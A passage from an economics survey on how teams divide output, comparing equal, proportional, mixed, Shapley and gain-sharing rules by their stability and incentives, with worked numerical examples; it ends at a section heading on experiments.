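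Other evidence suggests that insurance matters less. If lawyers formed firms mainly to spread risk, they should combine specialities that do well at different times. Garicano and Hubbard (2003) examined which kinds of lawyer work together and ruled out risk-sharing as an important influence on a firm's mix of fields. They did not study how partners in the same field divide profits, so they don't contradict Lang and Gordon directly. But nearly 45% of Hackett's multispeciality medical groups paid physicians purely by productivity, giving up most of the insurance that their mix of specialities could have provided.

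### When harming a colleague pays

A member whose share is proportional to her contribution can increase that share by making a colleague contribute less, for example by withholding information or spoiling the colleague's work. *Meritocracy, Efficiency, Incentives and Voting in Cooperative Production*, a survey of work on cooperatives, lists such sabotage as one of three limits on how far a cooperative should tie pay to contribution. The other two are that members may work too much and may vote for inefficient pay schemes.

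Suppose four members contribute 4 each and the output function is f(X) = √X. Total contribution is 16, output is 4, and each member gets 1 under equal or proportional sharing. One member then sabotages a colleague, whose effective contribution falls from 4 to 1. Output drops to 3.61. Under proportional sharing, the saboteur's payoff rises to 1.11 and the victim's falls to 0.28. Under equal sharing, everyone's payoff falls to 0.90, including the saboteur's.

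Under mixed sharing, sabotage starts to pay at a definite weight. If n identical members contribute equally, a small reduction in one member's effective contribution changes each colleague's pay, per unit lost, by

−[f′(X) − γ·f(X)/X]/n.

The first term in the brackets is the output that the team loses, and the second is the larger share that a colleague gains. The change is positive when γ exceeds the output elasticity, X·f′(X)/f(X). For √X the elasticity is one half, so in a team of identical members, whatever its size, no member gains from sabotage unless the proportional weight γ exceeds one half.

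The value of γ at which a member starts to gain from sabotage differs between members when their contributions are unequal. In a team whose members contribute 10, 2, 2 and 2, with the same output function, the strong member starts to gain once γ passes about 0.29, because she collects the largest part of any proportional payment. The weak members start to gain only at about 0.67.

This objection to proportional sharing doesn't apply under increasing returns. The weight γ can't exceed 1, so it stays below the elasticity, and sabotage doesn't pay even under purely proportional sharing. With f(X) = X^1.5, the saboteur in the team of four equals would see her own pay fall from 16 to 14.4 under proportional sharing, and to 11.7 under equal sharing.

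Sabotage is a more serious threat when extra contributions add little to the joint payoff. In the extreme case, a company divides a fixed bonus pool by performance. The pool doesn't grow with anyone's work, so its elasticity is zero and any weight on relative performance gives members a reason to harm each other. Dutcher, Oexl and colleagues (2021), in *Competitive versus cooperative incentives in team production with heterogeneous agents*, describe a dilemma for managers, since competitive pay may raise individual effort but may also reduce help and increase sabotage, especially in teams of mixed ability.

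Unequal pay can also reduce effort among people who dislike inequality. When partners divide profits unequally, any increase in total profit widens the gap between them. Bartling and von Siemens (2010), in *Equal Sharing Rules in Partnerships*, prove that if partners are averse to inequity, only equal sharing gives them the strongest possible incentive to work. They also show that the same aversion can make a partnership inefficient. Their result is of little use to a team whose able members mind subsidising others more than they mind unequal pay.

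### Do more equal organisations grow larger?

Farrell and Scotchmer's model suggests that equal sharing breaks a population into small teams. Morelli and Park (2014), in *Internal Hierarchy and Stable Coalition Structures*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study rival organisations, such as political parties, firms or gangs, whose members hold different ranks. An organisation's surplus rises with its size and its members' total ability. A system of organisations is stable if no group could leave, choose its own division of the surplus, and make some of its members better off and none worse off.

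Morelli and Park measure equality by comparing pay at each rank with pay at the rank above. They prove that, of two stable systems possible for the same population, the one with more equal pay across ranks has no more rival organisations than the other. The proof assumes an infinite population in which ability falls quickly enough from one person to the next. They extend the result to large finite populations under further conditions.

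Suppose each person's ability is 90% of the next abler person's, so that abilities run 100, 90, 81, 72.9 and so on. If everybody belongs to one organisation, each rank earns 90% of what the rank above earns. If two rival organisations take alternate people, one has members with abilities of 100, 81 and 65.6, and the other has 90, 72.9 and 59, so each rank earns only 81% of what the rank above earns. The single organisation is more equal by this measure, even though everyone's pay is the same in both systems.

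In this special case, the surplus is proportional to total ability once an organisation is large enough. The only stable way to pay people is to give each person exactly what she adds, which is proportional to her ability. So the more equal organisation in the example is using proportional sharing, and it looks more equal because it has no gaps in its ranks.

The two papers also differ in whether groups can choose their own sharing rule. Farrell and Scotchmer require every team to share equally, including any new team that people might leave to form. Morelli and Park let organisations pick their own rules, so an able person who feels underpaid can join with others on better terms. Morelli and Park also consider the case where one pay ratio binds everybody. With the abilities above, a single organisation is then stable only if each rank earns at least 90% and less than about 91% of what the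 rank above earns. If the required ratio is 95%, no arrangement is stable. Their theorem therefore does not support imposing equal pay on people of very different abilities, though it does show that small pay gaps between ranks are compatible with large organisations.

### Grouping people by what they contribute

Changing who shares with whom gives a stronger result for equal sharing. *Stability and welfare of 'merit-based' group-matching mechanisms in voluntary contribution games* (Nax, Murphy and Helbing, 2014) studies teams that split their output equally. Each person first decides whether to contribute. An authority then ranks everyone by contribution, with some degree of accuracy, and fills the groups from the top of the ranking down.

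In one worked example, sixteen people have one unit each and will be divided into groups of four. Each group multiplies its total contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every member, including the contributor. If the authority forms groups at random, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.4 of it, whatever the others do. So nobody contributes, everyone keeps 1, and the total is 16.

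If the ranking is perfectly accurate, there is also an equilibrium in which fourteen people contribute and two do not. Twelve of the contributors fill three groups and get 1.6 each. The last group contains the other two contributors, who get 0.8 each, and the two free-riders, who get 1.8 each. The total payoff is 24.4.

The contributors keep contributing because they don't know in advance which of them will end up in the last group. Each has a twelve in fourteen chance of earning 1.6 and a two in fourteen chance of earning 0.8, an average of about 1.49. If one of them stopped contributing, she would certainly land in the last group, which would then have only one contributor, and earn 1.4. The two free-riders have no reason to change, because one who started contributing would expect 1.52 instead of 1.8.

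Universal free-riding remains an equilibrium however accurate the ranking is, since a lone contributor gets 0.4 instead of 1. Nax and colleagues therefore ask which equilibrium would survive if people occasionally made mistakes. They find two accuracy thresholds, and below the lower one, universal free-riding is the only equilibrium. Between the two, people could sustain high contributions for a while, but in the long run occasional mistakes would lead them back to free-riding. Above the higher threshold, mistakes lead them towards high contributions. Nax and colleagues report that in experiments by Gunnthorsdottir and others, who introduced grouping by contribution, people settled close to the high-contribution equilibrium.

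In Farrell and Scotchmer's model, equal sharing also leads to teams of similar people, but exclusion doesn't improve the excluded person's work, because her ability is fixed. Nax and colleagues assume that everyone has the same resources and chooses whether to use them, so the prospect of a bad group gives people a reason to contribute. Their scheme would be much less help to someone who has little to contribute.

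It also loses part of the advantage of equal sharing, because the authority must observe contributions well enough to rank people, although it doesn't need the exact amounts that proportional sharing requires. Group sizes are fixed, and members can't reject their assigned partners or leave. The two unlucky contributors in the last group get 0.8, less than the 1 they would have kept if nobody had contributed, so they would leave if they could.

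## The case for a rule in between

Peterson concludes that real teams should balance equal and proportional sharing. In the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2, proportional sharing pays the strong member 40, 8.4 more than she could make alone. A mixed rule can give nearly all of that 8.4 to the weak members and still keep her on the team.

### How much of the payoff must be proportional

Under mixed sharing, a member who contributes x has no reason to leave on her own if

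[γ·x/X + (1 − γ)/n]·f(X) ≥ f(x).

Peterson works out this condition for f(X) = X^β, with β greater than 1. Dividing both sides by f(X) leaves (x/X)^β on the right, and solving for n gives the largest team in which she will stay:

n ≤ (1 − γ) / [(x/X)^β − γ·x/X].

When γ is at least (x/X)^(β−1), the denominator is zero or negative and there is no limit. The proportional part of her pay then covers her stand-alone value by itself, so it no longer matters how many people divide the equal part.

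The strong member supplies 62.5% of her team's total contribution. If that fraction stays the same as the team grows, she will accept a team of at most two under equal sharing or an even mix. She will accept up to five members if the weight on proportional sharing, γ, is 0.7, and any number from about 0.79. She will stay in a team of four if γ is just over 0.65. She then gets 31.6 and the weak members get 10.8 each, compared with 8 under purely proportional sharing. This weight may differ from the one that makes members work the right amount and from the one they would vote for.

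The weight a team needs to put on proportional sharing also depends on its returns to scale. If output were X², a weight of 0.375 would keep the strong member in the same team, but with output of X^1.1, the weight would have to be 0.92. Under constant returns, only purely proportional sharing keeps her, because teamwork then produces no gain to redistribute.

Peterson's limit is based only on whether one member would leave alone, so it can be far below the weight required. Suppose the members contribute 10, 10, 1 and 1. A weight of 0.28 is enough to stop either strong member from leaving alone. But the two could leave together and make 44.7 each, and the team needs a weight of about 0.90 to prevent that.

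### Dividing the gain instead of the total

Because the mixed rule ignores what members could make alone, the team has to work out a safe γ. The team could instead pay each member her stand-alone value first and divide only the gain from working together. The four members would make 40.1 separately and 64 as a team, so the gain is 23.9.

The equal-gain rule divides this gain equally. Each member receives

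f(x) + [f(X) − (sum of all members' stand-alone values)]/n,

which comes to 37.6 for the strong member and 8.8 for each weak one. Nobody wants to leave alone as long as the team has any gain to divide.

The team could also divide the gain in proportion to stand-alone values. This is the same as dividing the whole output in that proportion, since either way each member gets her stand-alone value multiplied by 64/40.1, or about 1.6. The strong member receives 50.5 and each weak member 4.5.

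In 1987 the economist Hervé Moulin compared equal and proportional division of a gain among people who differ only in what they could earn elsewhere. He used four axioms, meaning conditions that a reasonable rule might meet:

- **Separability.** How a group's combined share is split within the group depends only on the size of that share and on the stand-alone values of the group's own members.
- **No advantageous reallocation.** No group can increase its combined share by shifting stand-alone value among its members.
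- **Additivity.** Each member's share grows in a straight line with the gain.
- **Path independence.** The team can divide part of the gain, add those payments to the members' stand-alone values and then divide the rest, and everyone ends up with the same amount.

Equal and proportional division satisfy all four axioms, and no other rule satisfies more than two. For any two of the axioms, infinitely many compromises between equal and proportional division satisfy both.

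A compromise therefore has to give up at least two of these properties. Suppose the team of four divides half of the gain equally and half in proportion to stand-alone values. The strong member's share of the gain is 12.4 if the team pays it out at once. If the team pays it in two equal instalments, she gets only 12.0, because the first instalment makes the members' positions more equal before the second. Members could therefore disagree about how often to pay out the gain.

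### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each member her average marginal contribution. If members join the team one at a time, a member's marginal contribution is the output she adds when she joins. The Shapley value averages this over every possible joining order.

The strong member is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last. She adds 31.6, 38.7, 44.4 or 49.3 in these positions, an average of 41.0. The weak members divide the remaining 23.0, or 7.7 each.

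*The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) recounts an appealing defence of this rule by Roger Myerson. He showed that it is the only rule that pays out the whole output and lets any two members gain equally from each other's presence. In the team of four, the strong member and a weak member would each be paid 2.76 less if the other left. Under proportional sharing, the strong member gains 2.6 from each weak member's presence, and each weak member gains 3.1 from hers.

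The Shapley value is in the core whenever each member adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one. This condition holds for X^1.5, but it is stricter than the condition for proportional sharing, which requires only that output per unit never falls. Suppose three investors put in 300, 300 and 200 at the returns Di Luca and colleagues use, which are 20% on totals below 500 and 30% on totals of 500 or more. Under the Shapley value, the two large investors get 88.3 each, or 176.7 together. They could make 180 without the third investor, so this division is not in the core. Proportional sharing would give them exactly 180.

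### Proportional to what?

| Rule | Strong member | Each weak member | Who could do better by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 16 | 16 | Strong member, alone or with one or two weak ones |
| Mixed sharing, γ = ⅔ | 32 | 10.7 | Nobody |
| Equal gain | 37.6 | 8.8 | Nobody |
| Proportional to contribution | 40 | 8 | Nobody |
| Shapley value | 41.0 | 7.7 | Nobody |
| Proportional to stand-alone value | 50.5 | 4.5 | The three weak members together |

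The strong member's pay differs by more than 10 between the two proportional rules, and only the rule based on contributions keeps the team together. When pay is proportional to what each member could make alone, the three weak members receive 13.5 in total, but they could make 14.7 without the strong member. The rules differ because she contributes five times as much as a weak member but, with increasing returns, could make eleven times as much alone. A team that agrees to proportional pay therefore still has to decide what pay is proportional to.

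Funaki, Koriyama, Nakada and Tamura defend the stand-alone version in *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025). They accept that it ignores what subteams could produce, which is why it fails here. But they argue that it needs only the team's output and each member's stand-alone value, while subteams' values can be noisy or hard to find out. This is reasonable where people can leave only one at a time. But where three junior partners could set up a firm together, what they could produce together matters most, and the rule ignores it.

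Béal and colleagues fix the rule by dividing the output in layers. Each member first gets her stand-alone value. Each pair then divides whatever it produces beyond its members' stand-alone values, each trio divides whatever its members and pairs do not account for, and so on. The Shapley value divides each subteam's layer equally among its members, while their "proportional Shapley value" divides it in proportion to the members' stand-alone values. The strong member and one weak member together produce 7.1 more than they would apart. The Shapley value gives each of them half of this, while the proportional version gives the strong member 6.5 of it.

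Summed over all the layers, the strong member receives 48.1 and each weak member 5.3. The three weak members now get 15.9 together, so they stay. They get more because the strong member no longer takes a share of what they produce among themselves. Béal and colleagues show that their rule's payoffs are in the core whenever each member adds more to a larger team.

### Compromises derived from axioms

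*Compromising between the proportional and equal division values* (Zou, van den Brink and Funaki, 2020) studies a broad family of mixed rules. Each rule divides part of the output in proportion to stand-alone values and the rest equally. The proportional part can be a fixed fraction of the output, or it can depend on what the subteams could produce. If it equals the sum of the stand-alone values, the result is the equal-gain rule.

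Zou and colleagues then ask which of these rules are consistent when a member leaves with her share. A rule is consistent if the remaining members, dividing the rest of the output by the same rule, get the same amounts as before. A fixed mix is not consistent. When half of the output is divided equally and half in proportion to stand-alone value, the strong member gets 33.2. If one weak member leaves with her 10.3 and the others apply the same mix to what remains, the strong member gets only 31.8.

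Only two kinds of rule in the family pass. One is purely proportional division by stand-alone value. The other mixes the equal-gain rule with equal sharing, so that each member receives a fraction of her stand-alone value and an equal share of the rest. In the team of four, that fraction must be at least 0.72 to keep the strong member, so she will want it written into the contract. A partnership that expects people to retire one by one has a good reason to prefer this kind of mix to Peterson's.

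The order in which a compromise applies its two principles also matters. The equal-gain rule pays each member their own stand-alone value and shares the gain equally. The reverse would pay everyone the average stand-alone value, 10.0, and divide the gain in proportion. The strong member would receive 28.9 and leave. In *Sharing the surplus and proportional values*, Zou, van den Brink and Funaki (2022) allow the first payment to lie anywhere between a member's own stand-alone value and the average. In this game, the strong member stays if the weight on members' own values is at least about 0.13, but the weak members leave together if it is above about 0.95.

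Another compromise mixes equal sharing with the Shapley value, which pays nothing to a member who adds nothing to any subteam. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) describes these mixtures, called "egalitarian Shapley values". *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) points out that the equal part guarantees a minimum income even to someone who contributes nothing. The rest of the team has to fund that income. Lim (2026), *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, gives a formula for the smallest weight on the Shapley value that leaves the division in the core. For the team of four, this weight is 0.62, close to the 0.65 that Peterson's mix requires. For a team in which two members produce everything and a third adds nothing, the weight is 1, so any guaranteed income for the third gives the other two a reason to leave.

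*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) guarantees a minimum in a different way when people hold claims on a limited sum. Each person first receives their claim up to a common floor, and the rule divides the remainder in proportion to the part of each claim above the floor. People whose claims stay above the floor cannot gain by shifting claims among themselves, so the rule keeps much of Moulin's second axiom.

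In *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games*, Gilles and van den Brink (2025) describe a general method that starts from the least and the most each member could reasonably claim. Everyone gets their lower figure plus the same fraction of the gap between the two, with the fraction set so that the payments add up to the output. If the lower figure is a member's stand-alone value and the upper one is what the team would lose without that member, the strong member gets 41.2. They argue that no compromise is best for every application. The rules also differ fairly little in the team of four, where the equal-gain rule, proportional sharing by contribution, the Shapley value and this compromise all pay the strong member between 37 and 42.

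### Members who switch teams or join late

These rules divide the output of a team that already exists. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) studies people who move between a fixed number of companies whenever a move would raise their pay. In the model, each person adds less to a larger company than to a smaller one. These diminishing returns would break up every team if people could leave with the technology and work alone, but here they cannot.

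In their first scheme, a company pays each person her marginal contribution to its current staff. Suppose two companies each produce √X, where X is the total contributed by their own staff, and four people contribute 4 each. If three of them work for one company, each adds 0.64 to its output but would add 0.83 at the other. When one of them moves, her pay and total output both rise by 0.19. Every profitable move raises total output in this way, so the moves must eventually stop. The drawback is that wages don't use up all the output. Each company of two produces 2.8 and pays out 1.7, and the rest goes to its owners.

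In the second scheme, each person earns what she adds to the output of the colleagues who arrived before her. The scheme pays out the whole output and protects seniority, since nobody's pay falls when someone new arrives. The third scheme pays Shapley values. Augustine and colleagues prove that all three schemes have stable assignments, in which nobody gains by moving alone, and that every stable assignment produces at least half of the greatest possible total output. The assignment with the greatest output is stable under the first two schemes but may not be under Shapley pay, where even the best stable assignment can lose almost half of that output in large populations.

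These results do not carry over to increasing returns. In the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the members' marginal contributions add up to about 20 more than the team's output. The team could deduct 5.0 from each member's payment, which leaves the strong member with 44.3, or cut every payment by the same percentage, which leaves her with 37.5. Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2025), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, show that their axioms allow only these two ways of making individual payments add up to the total. The team therefore still has to choose between equal and proportional sharing, in this case to divide the shortfall.

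Under increasing returns, the team's payoff still covers everyone's share in the seniority scheme, but Lim shows that the scheme gives people a reason to wait. If four members contribute 4 each, the first to join adds 8 and the last adds 22.4, so everyone would like to be last. The final division can be in the core even though nobody wants to join first.

Lim proposes paying existing members part of what each newcomer adds. When the second member joins, output rises by 14.6. She could keep 11.3 and the first member could receive the other 3.3, which would leave them with equal payoffs. If the team does the same each time someone joins, all four finish with 16, whatever order they join in. Lim proves that such transfers can produce any division of the full output without giving anyone a reason to wait, provided that everyone has committed to joining eventually and the team can sometimes charge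 members as well as pay them.

The size of these transfers matters. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (2025) considers a rule that divides each newcomer's marginal contribution equally among everyone present, and notes that the rule can reward people who add nothing. It would also discourage a strong latecomer. If the member who contributes 10 joined after the three weak members, she would add 49.3 and receive 12.3.

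Gain-sharing rules have their own problem, because payoffs can depend on the order in which people sign agreements. In Heitzig (2026), *Does the grand coalition form?*, people sign agreements one after another, and each new agreement divides the gain over the situation without it. Suppose the strong member first pairs up with one weak member, the two split their gain equally, and all four later split the further gain equally. The early partner ends up with 10.6 and the two latecomers with 7.0 each, although all three weak members contribute 2.

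Heitzig proves that once such an agreement covers everybody, nobody dissolves it, however patient the members are. He also proves that three people always reach a full agreement, and that larger groups do if they care little about the future or if their disagreements over the division are small relative to the gain. Whether other groups always do is unknown, because their members may keep forming and dissolving partial agreements in the hope of a better starting point.

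### What each rule has to measure

A drawback of a rule in between is that the team still has to estimate contributions, though mistakes have less effect than under proportional sharing. At γ = 0.65, an error in a member's recorded share of contributions changes her pay by 65% as much.

But mixing also reduces the team's margin for error in measuring contributions. Under purely proportional sharing, the team of four can record the strong member's contribution of 10 as low as 5.9 without losing her. At γ = 0.8, that limit rises to about 7.5, and at the lowest γ that keeps her, any underestimate drives her away. A team with poor records should therefore set γ well above the minimum, which leaves less for the weak members, or look for a rule based on something it can measure better.

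The gain-sharing rules use stand-alone values instead of contributions. A team may be able to judge these values from outside offers or members' earlier earnings, but members have a reason to exaggerate them. If a weak member persuades the team that she could make 3.8 alone instead of 2.8, her pay rises by 0.75 under the equal-gain rule and by 1.4 under division in proportion to stand-alone value.

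The Shapley value requires the most information. Unless the team already knows how output depends on contributions, it needs to know the output of every possible subteam, including the whole team. That is 15 figures for a team of four and more than a million for a team of twenty, nearly all of them for groups that have never worked on their own.

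## Which subteams gain by leaving or by excluding others

Under increasing returns, proportional sharing gives no subteam a reason to leave, whoever the members are. With equal sharing, whether a subteam gains by leaving depends on how unequal the contributions are, how many members the team has, and how fast output rises with total contribution.

### The test for equal sharing

Suppose a team S has |S| members and one of its subteams, B, has |B|. Under equal sharing, B receives the fraction |B|/|S| of the team's output. Alone it would produce f(X_B), so it has no reason to leave if its payment is at least that much. Dividing both amounts by |B| gives Peterson's condition:

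f(X_S)/|S| ≥ f(X_B)/|B|.

Under equal sharing, no subteam can gain by leaving if none has a higher output per head than the whole team. A team of twenty has more than a million subteams, but it is enough to check nineteen, one for each size below twenty. Among subteams of the same size, the one made up of the top contributors produces the most, so if the top three can't do better by leaving, no other three can.

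The table shows the test for two teams with f(X) = X^1.5. In each, four members contribute 16 in total and produce 64, so everyone gets 16.

| Who works without the rest | Earnings each, team of 10, 2, 2, 2 | Earnings each, team of 5, 5, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top contributor | 31.6 | 11.2 |
| Top two | 20.8 | 15.8 |
| Top three | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Nobody leaves | 16 | 16 |

In the first team, the strong member gains most by leaving alone, and every weak member she takes along reduces her gain. In the second team, nobody gains by leaving alone or with one partner. But the three strong members would earn 19.4 each without the fourth, because he adds only 5.9 to output and receives 16.

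The second team is within Peterson's limit on team size, which allows up to five members here but considers only the case of a member leaving alone. Yet this team is harder to hold together than the first. To satisfy its three strong members, mixed sharing must give the proportional part a weight of about 0.84, compared with 0.65 in the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2.

If the strong member leaves the first team, total output falls from 64 to 46.3. A split in the second team reduces total output only to 59.1, but it cuts the fourth member's income from 16 to 1.

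These calculations give the same result whether three members leave or expel the fourth. In a real firm the difference may matter a great deal, because people who leave often have to give up the firm's name, clients or equipment. If leavers lost a fifth of their output this way, the three would make only 15.5 each by leaving, so they would stay, but they could still make 19.4 each by expelling the fourth. Making members lose output when they leave therefore protects a weak member only if the team also restricts expulsion.

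No output function makes equal sharing stable for every team. As Peterson points out, a team can always add people who contribute almost nothing. Output then barely changes while the number of shares grows, so each member's payoff can become arbitrarily small. Proportional sharing avoids this problem because someone who contributes almost nothing receives almost nothing.

### How much newcomers must contribute

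The same test shows which newcomers an equal-sharing team should accept. Suppose a group A wants to join an existing team B, and A has r times as many people as B. Let a be the average contribution in A and b the average in B. If f(X) = X^β, admitting A multiplies output by (1 + r·a/b)^β and the number of people by 1 + r. The members of B lose nothing if output grows at least as much as headcount, which means that

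a/b ≥ ((1 + r)^(1/β) − 1)/r.

This threshold follows from Peterson's condition. For β = 1.5, one person who joins a team of five (r = 0.2) must contribute at least 0.65 times the team's average. If five people join (r = 1), they must contribute at least 0.59 times that average on average, and if 25 join (r = 5), at least 0.46 times.

Existing members require a higher average contribution from newcomers when the newcomers are few. A single recruit to a very large team barely changes its scale, and must contribute at least 1/β of the existing members' average, or two thirds of it when β is 1.5. A large group of recruits can contribute less on average because it raises output per unit contributed by more. Under constant returns, a larger team produces no more per unit contributed, so newcomers must match the existing average whatever their number.

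Peterson finds a similar pattern in plots where the members of A choose their own contribution. The team is least stable when B is much larger than A, and in the plot with equal numbers nobody has a reason to break away. Equal numbers do not guarantee stability, because newcomers who contribute less than 0.59 of the existing average would still lower everyone's payoff, but in the plotted case A's members choose to contribute enough to avoid this.

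Because of the effect of numbers, an equal-sharing team may reject applicants one at a time even though it would gain by admitting them together. Suppose five members each contribute 4 and earn 17.9. Admitting a sixth person who would contribute 2.5 would reduce everyone's pay to 17.8, so the team refuses. If five such people joined at once, all ten members would earn 18.5, but a team that votes on each applicant separately would reject every one of them.

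### Who gains from equal shares

Equal sharing pays a member more than proportional sharing whenever she contributes less than the team's average. The total is the same under both rules, so the extra comes from the other members. In the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2, switching from proportional to equal sharing raises each weak member's gain from belonging to the team from 5.2 to 13.2, and turns the strong member's gain of 8.4 into a loss of 15.6.

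The weak members already had a reason to stay under proportional sharing, so the stronger reason they have under equal sharing does not help the team survive. The team survives only if every member gains something from it.

### Which rules always lead to stable teams

A team that fails the test may split into smaller teams that are stable. Farrell and Scotchmer proved that this always happens under equal sharing. *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation* (Pycia, 2010) identifies which other sharing rules have the same property.

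Pycia's condition, called pairwise alignment, is that any two people rank all the teams that could contain them both in the same order, except the team that contains the whole population. He assumes that people can form teams freely and that each member's pay rises continuously, and without limit, as the team's output grows. He proves that a stable partition then exists for every possible pattern of team outputs if and only if the sharing rule meets this condition.

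If a rule gives each member of a team a fixed fraction of the team's output, the condition requires only that the ratio between two people's shares be the same in every team they could join together. Equal sharing meets this condition because the ratio is always one. Proportional sharing also meets it, since someone who contributes 6 always receives three times as much as someone who contributes 2.

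Mixed sharing fails this test when contributions differ. Its equal part narrows the gap between two members' payoffs, and does so more in a team with a higher average contribution. Two people can therefore disagree about which team is better, and this can prevent any stable arrangement. For example, suppose a job takes exactly two people, and A, B and C would contribute 9, 3 and 1.

| Pair | Output | Equal sharing | Proportional sharing | Even mix |
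|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 40 and 40 | 60 and 20 | 50 and 30 |
| A and C | 70 | 35 and 35 | 63 and 7 | 49 and 21 |
| B and C | 52 | 26 and 26 | 39 and 13 | 32.5 and 19.5 |

Under equal sharing, A and B work together, and neither gains by leaving to join C. Under proportional sharing, B and C work together. Under the even mix of the two rules, A prefers B, B prefers C and C prefers A, so no pair is stable.

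Pycia gives an example with a different rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which in his version divides output in proportion to how much each member would value having all of it. Two firms, F and G, compete for two workers. Worker 1 gets 13.0 in a team with G and worker 2, but would get 13.9 in a team with only F. F gets 13.1 with worker 1, but would get 13.9 with worker 2. Worker 2 gets 11.1 with F, but would get 11.4 by returning to the team with G and worker 1, which restarts the cycle.

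The theorem means that under mixed sharing, some patterns of output, though not all, leave people with no stable way to sort themselves into teams. A team with strongly increasing returns may still hold together well under a mixed rule with a suitable weight. But if it breaks up, equal or proportional sharing, unlike mixed sharing, would guarantee that its members could settle into new teams.

Pycia also gives a reason to prefer equal sharing. Suppose each possible team's output is random, with a probability distribution that depends only on the team's size. Then, under some technical conditions, equal sharing makes the whole population more likely to stay in one team than any other rule that divides all the output and always allows a stable partition.

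Suppose four people always divide output in the ratio 10 : 2 : 2 : 2. The three people with small shares together receive only 37.5% of the output, so they will leave if they can produce more than that on their own. Any group of three that includes the first person receives 87.5% and is much less likely to leave. Equal sharing gives every group of three 75%. This makes the three groups that include the first person more likely to leave and the remaining group much less likely to, and Pycia proves that the overall chance of a breakup falls.

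This result differs from the proof that proportional sharing is safest because the two make opposite assumptions about output. In Pycia's random model, a person with a large share is no more productive than anyone else. In Peterson's model, a member's contribution determines what she could produce elsewhere. A team stays together when each subteam receives at least what it could make on its own. Equal shares work well for this when subteams of the same size are about equally productive, while proportional shares work well when output depends on contributions.

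### Dividing a prize of fixed size

Some teams compete for a prize instead of producing something, as when parties form a coalition government and divide a fixed number of ministries. Suppose three players have strengths 4, 3 and 2, and any alliance with more than half the total strength wins a prize of 9. No player can win alone, but any two can win together.

| Alliance | Proportional sharing | Equal sharing |
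|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 5.1 and 3.9 | 4.5 each |
| 4 and 2 | 6 and 3 | 4.5 each |
| 3 and 2 | 5.4 and 3.6 | 4.5 each |

Under proportional sharing, the two weaker players prefer each other, so they ally and the strongest player gets nothing. Under equal sharing, each player is indifferent between the two possible partners, and being stronger is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

Proportional sharing protects strong members of a productive team but leads to their exclusion when the prize is fixed. A member's pay is x·f(X)/X in both cases. Under increasing returns, a strong partner raises f(X)/X. With a fixed prize, f(X) stays at 9 for any winning alliance, so added strength lowers f(X)/X, and every member wants the weakest partners who are still strong enough to win.

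These alliances are stable only if the sharing rule binds every alliance that might form. If players could divide the prize freely, the excluded player could always draw away one of the allies by offering a larger share. No matter how the three players divide the prize of 9, some two of them receive at most 6 in total, and those two could form an alliance and take all 9. The core is therefore empty.

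*Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) extends this reasoning to larger groups. Equal sharing favours the winning alliance with the fewest members, and proportional sharing favours the one with the least total strength. In one version of the model, the winners eliminate the losers and can then turn on each other, so players who look ahead join only alliances that won't later split.

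In his main example, six players have strengths of 29, 26.5, 20, 2.499, 2.4 and 2.39. The two strongest could beat the rest, but the stronger of them would then eliminate the other, so they don't ally on their own. Under equal sharing, the three strongest ally and exclude the three weak ones. Under proportional sharing, the other five ally against the strongest player, which gives the second-strongest 49% of the prize instead of 35% in the alliance of three.

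Players can disagree about which alliance to form when sharing is partly equal and partly proportional. With a weight of 0.55 on the proportional part, the second-strongest player prefers the alliance of five, where he would get 36.1%, to the alliance of three, where he would get 34.3%. The third-strongest prefers the alliance of three, where he would get 29.6% instead of 29.5%. Jandoc's figures imply that players agree on the alliance of five if the proportional weight is above about 0.91 and on the alliance of three if it is below about 0.46, and that they disagree at almost every weight in between.

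The disagreement disappears if losing players stay in the game. Two of the three strongest players are then enough to form a lasting alliance, and any weight on proportional sharing favours the pair with strengths of 26.5 and 20. This pair again excludes the strongest player.

### When winning is uncertain

In the cases so far, a strong enough alliance was certain to win. When the outcome is uncertain, a stronger partner makes victory more likely. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024) studies this case with three animals of unequal strength. Two of them fight, and the third may help either one or stay out.

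An alliance's fighting strength is s times the sum of its members' strengths, where s measures how well they fight together. Its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total fighting strength. Each member of a losing side loses k times the prize.

If winners divide the prize equally, a helper's share doesn't depend on whom it helps, so it always does better with the stronger partner. The two weaker animals therefore never support each other. If winners divide the prize in proportion to strength, a stronger partner also takes more of it. With no cost of losing, a helper of strength h who supports an animal of strength f against one of strength g can expect the prize multiplied by

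s·h / (s·(h + f) + g).

When s is greater than 1, proportional sharing gives the helper a larger expected payoff from joining the weaker partner. Suppose the strengths are 4, 3 and 2, the prize is 9 and s is 2. Under proportional sharing, the weakest animal can expect 2.6 from helping the middle one and 2.4 from helping the strongest. Under equal sharing, it can expect 3.2 and 3.6. Uncertainty thus breaks the tie that equal sharing produced in the earlier example in favour of the strongest animal.

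A penalty for losing makes weak partners less attractive. Ihara shows that the two weaker animals can support each other only if s is greater than 1 + 2k. If the penalty is a fifth of the prize, their combined fighting strength must be more than 1.4 times the sum of their separate strengths. The strongest animal can have the lowest expected payoff of the three only if s is greater than 1 + 3k.

The same sharing rules can lead to different alliances in other models. Ihara describes a model by Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt in which allies share equally, but only the two weakest animals can form a pair. Each animal knows only its own strength and seeks allies only if that strength is below some threshold, so the strong one fights alone. The sharing rule therefore doesn't determine who allies with whom unless everyone knows how strong the others are and is willing to join them.

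Ihara notes that nobody has tested the models' predictions against records of primate coalitions. In those records, lower-ranking males attacked a higher-ranking one in only 16 of 128 coalitions observed among male crested macaques, but in 8 of 13 in one group of chimpanzees. To test the predictions, researchers would also need to know what the winners gained and how they divided it.

### Experiments with unequal players

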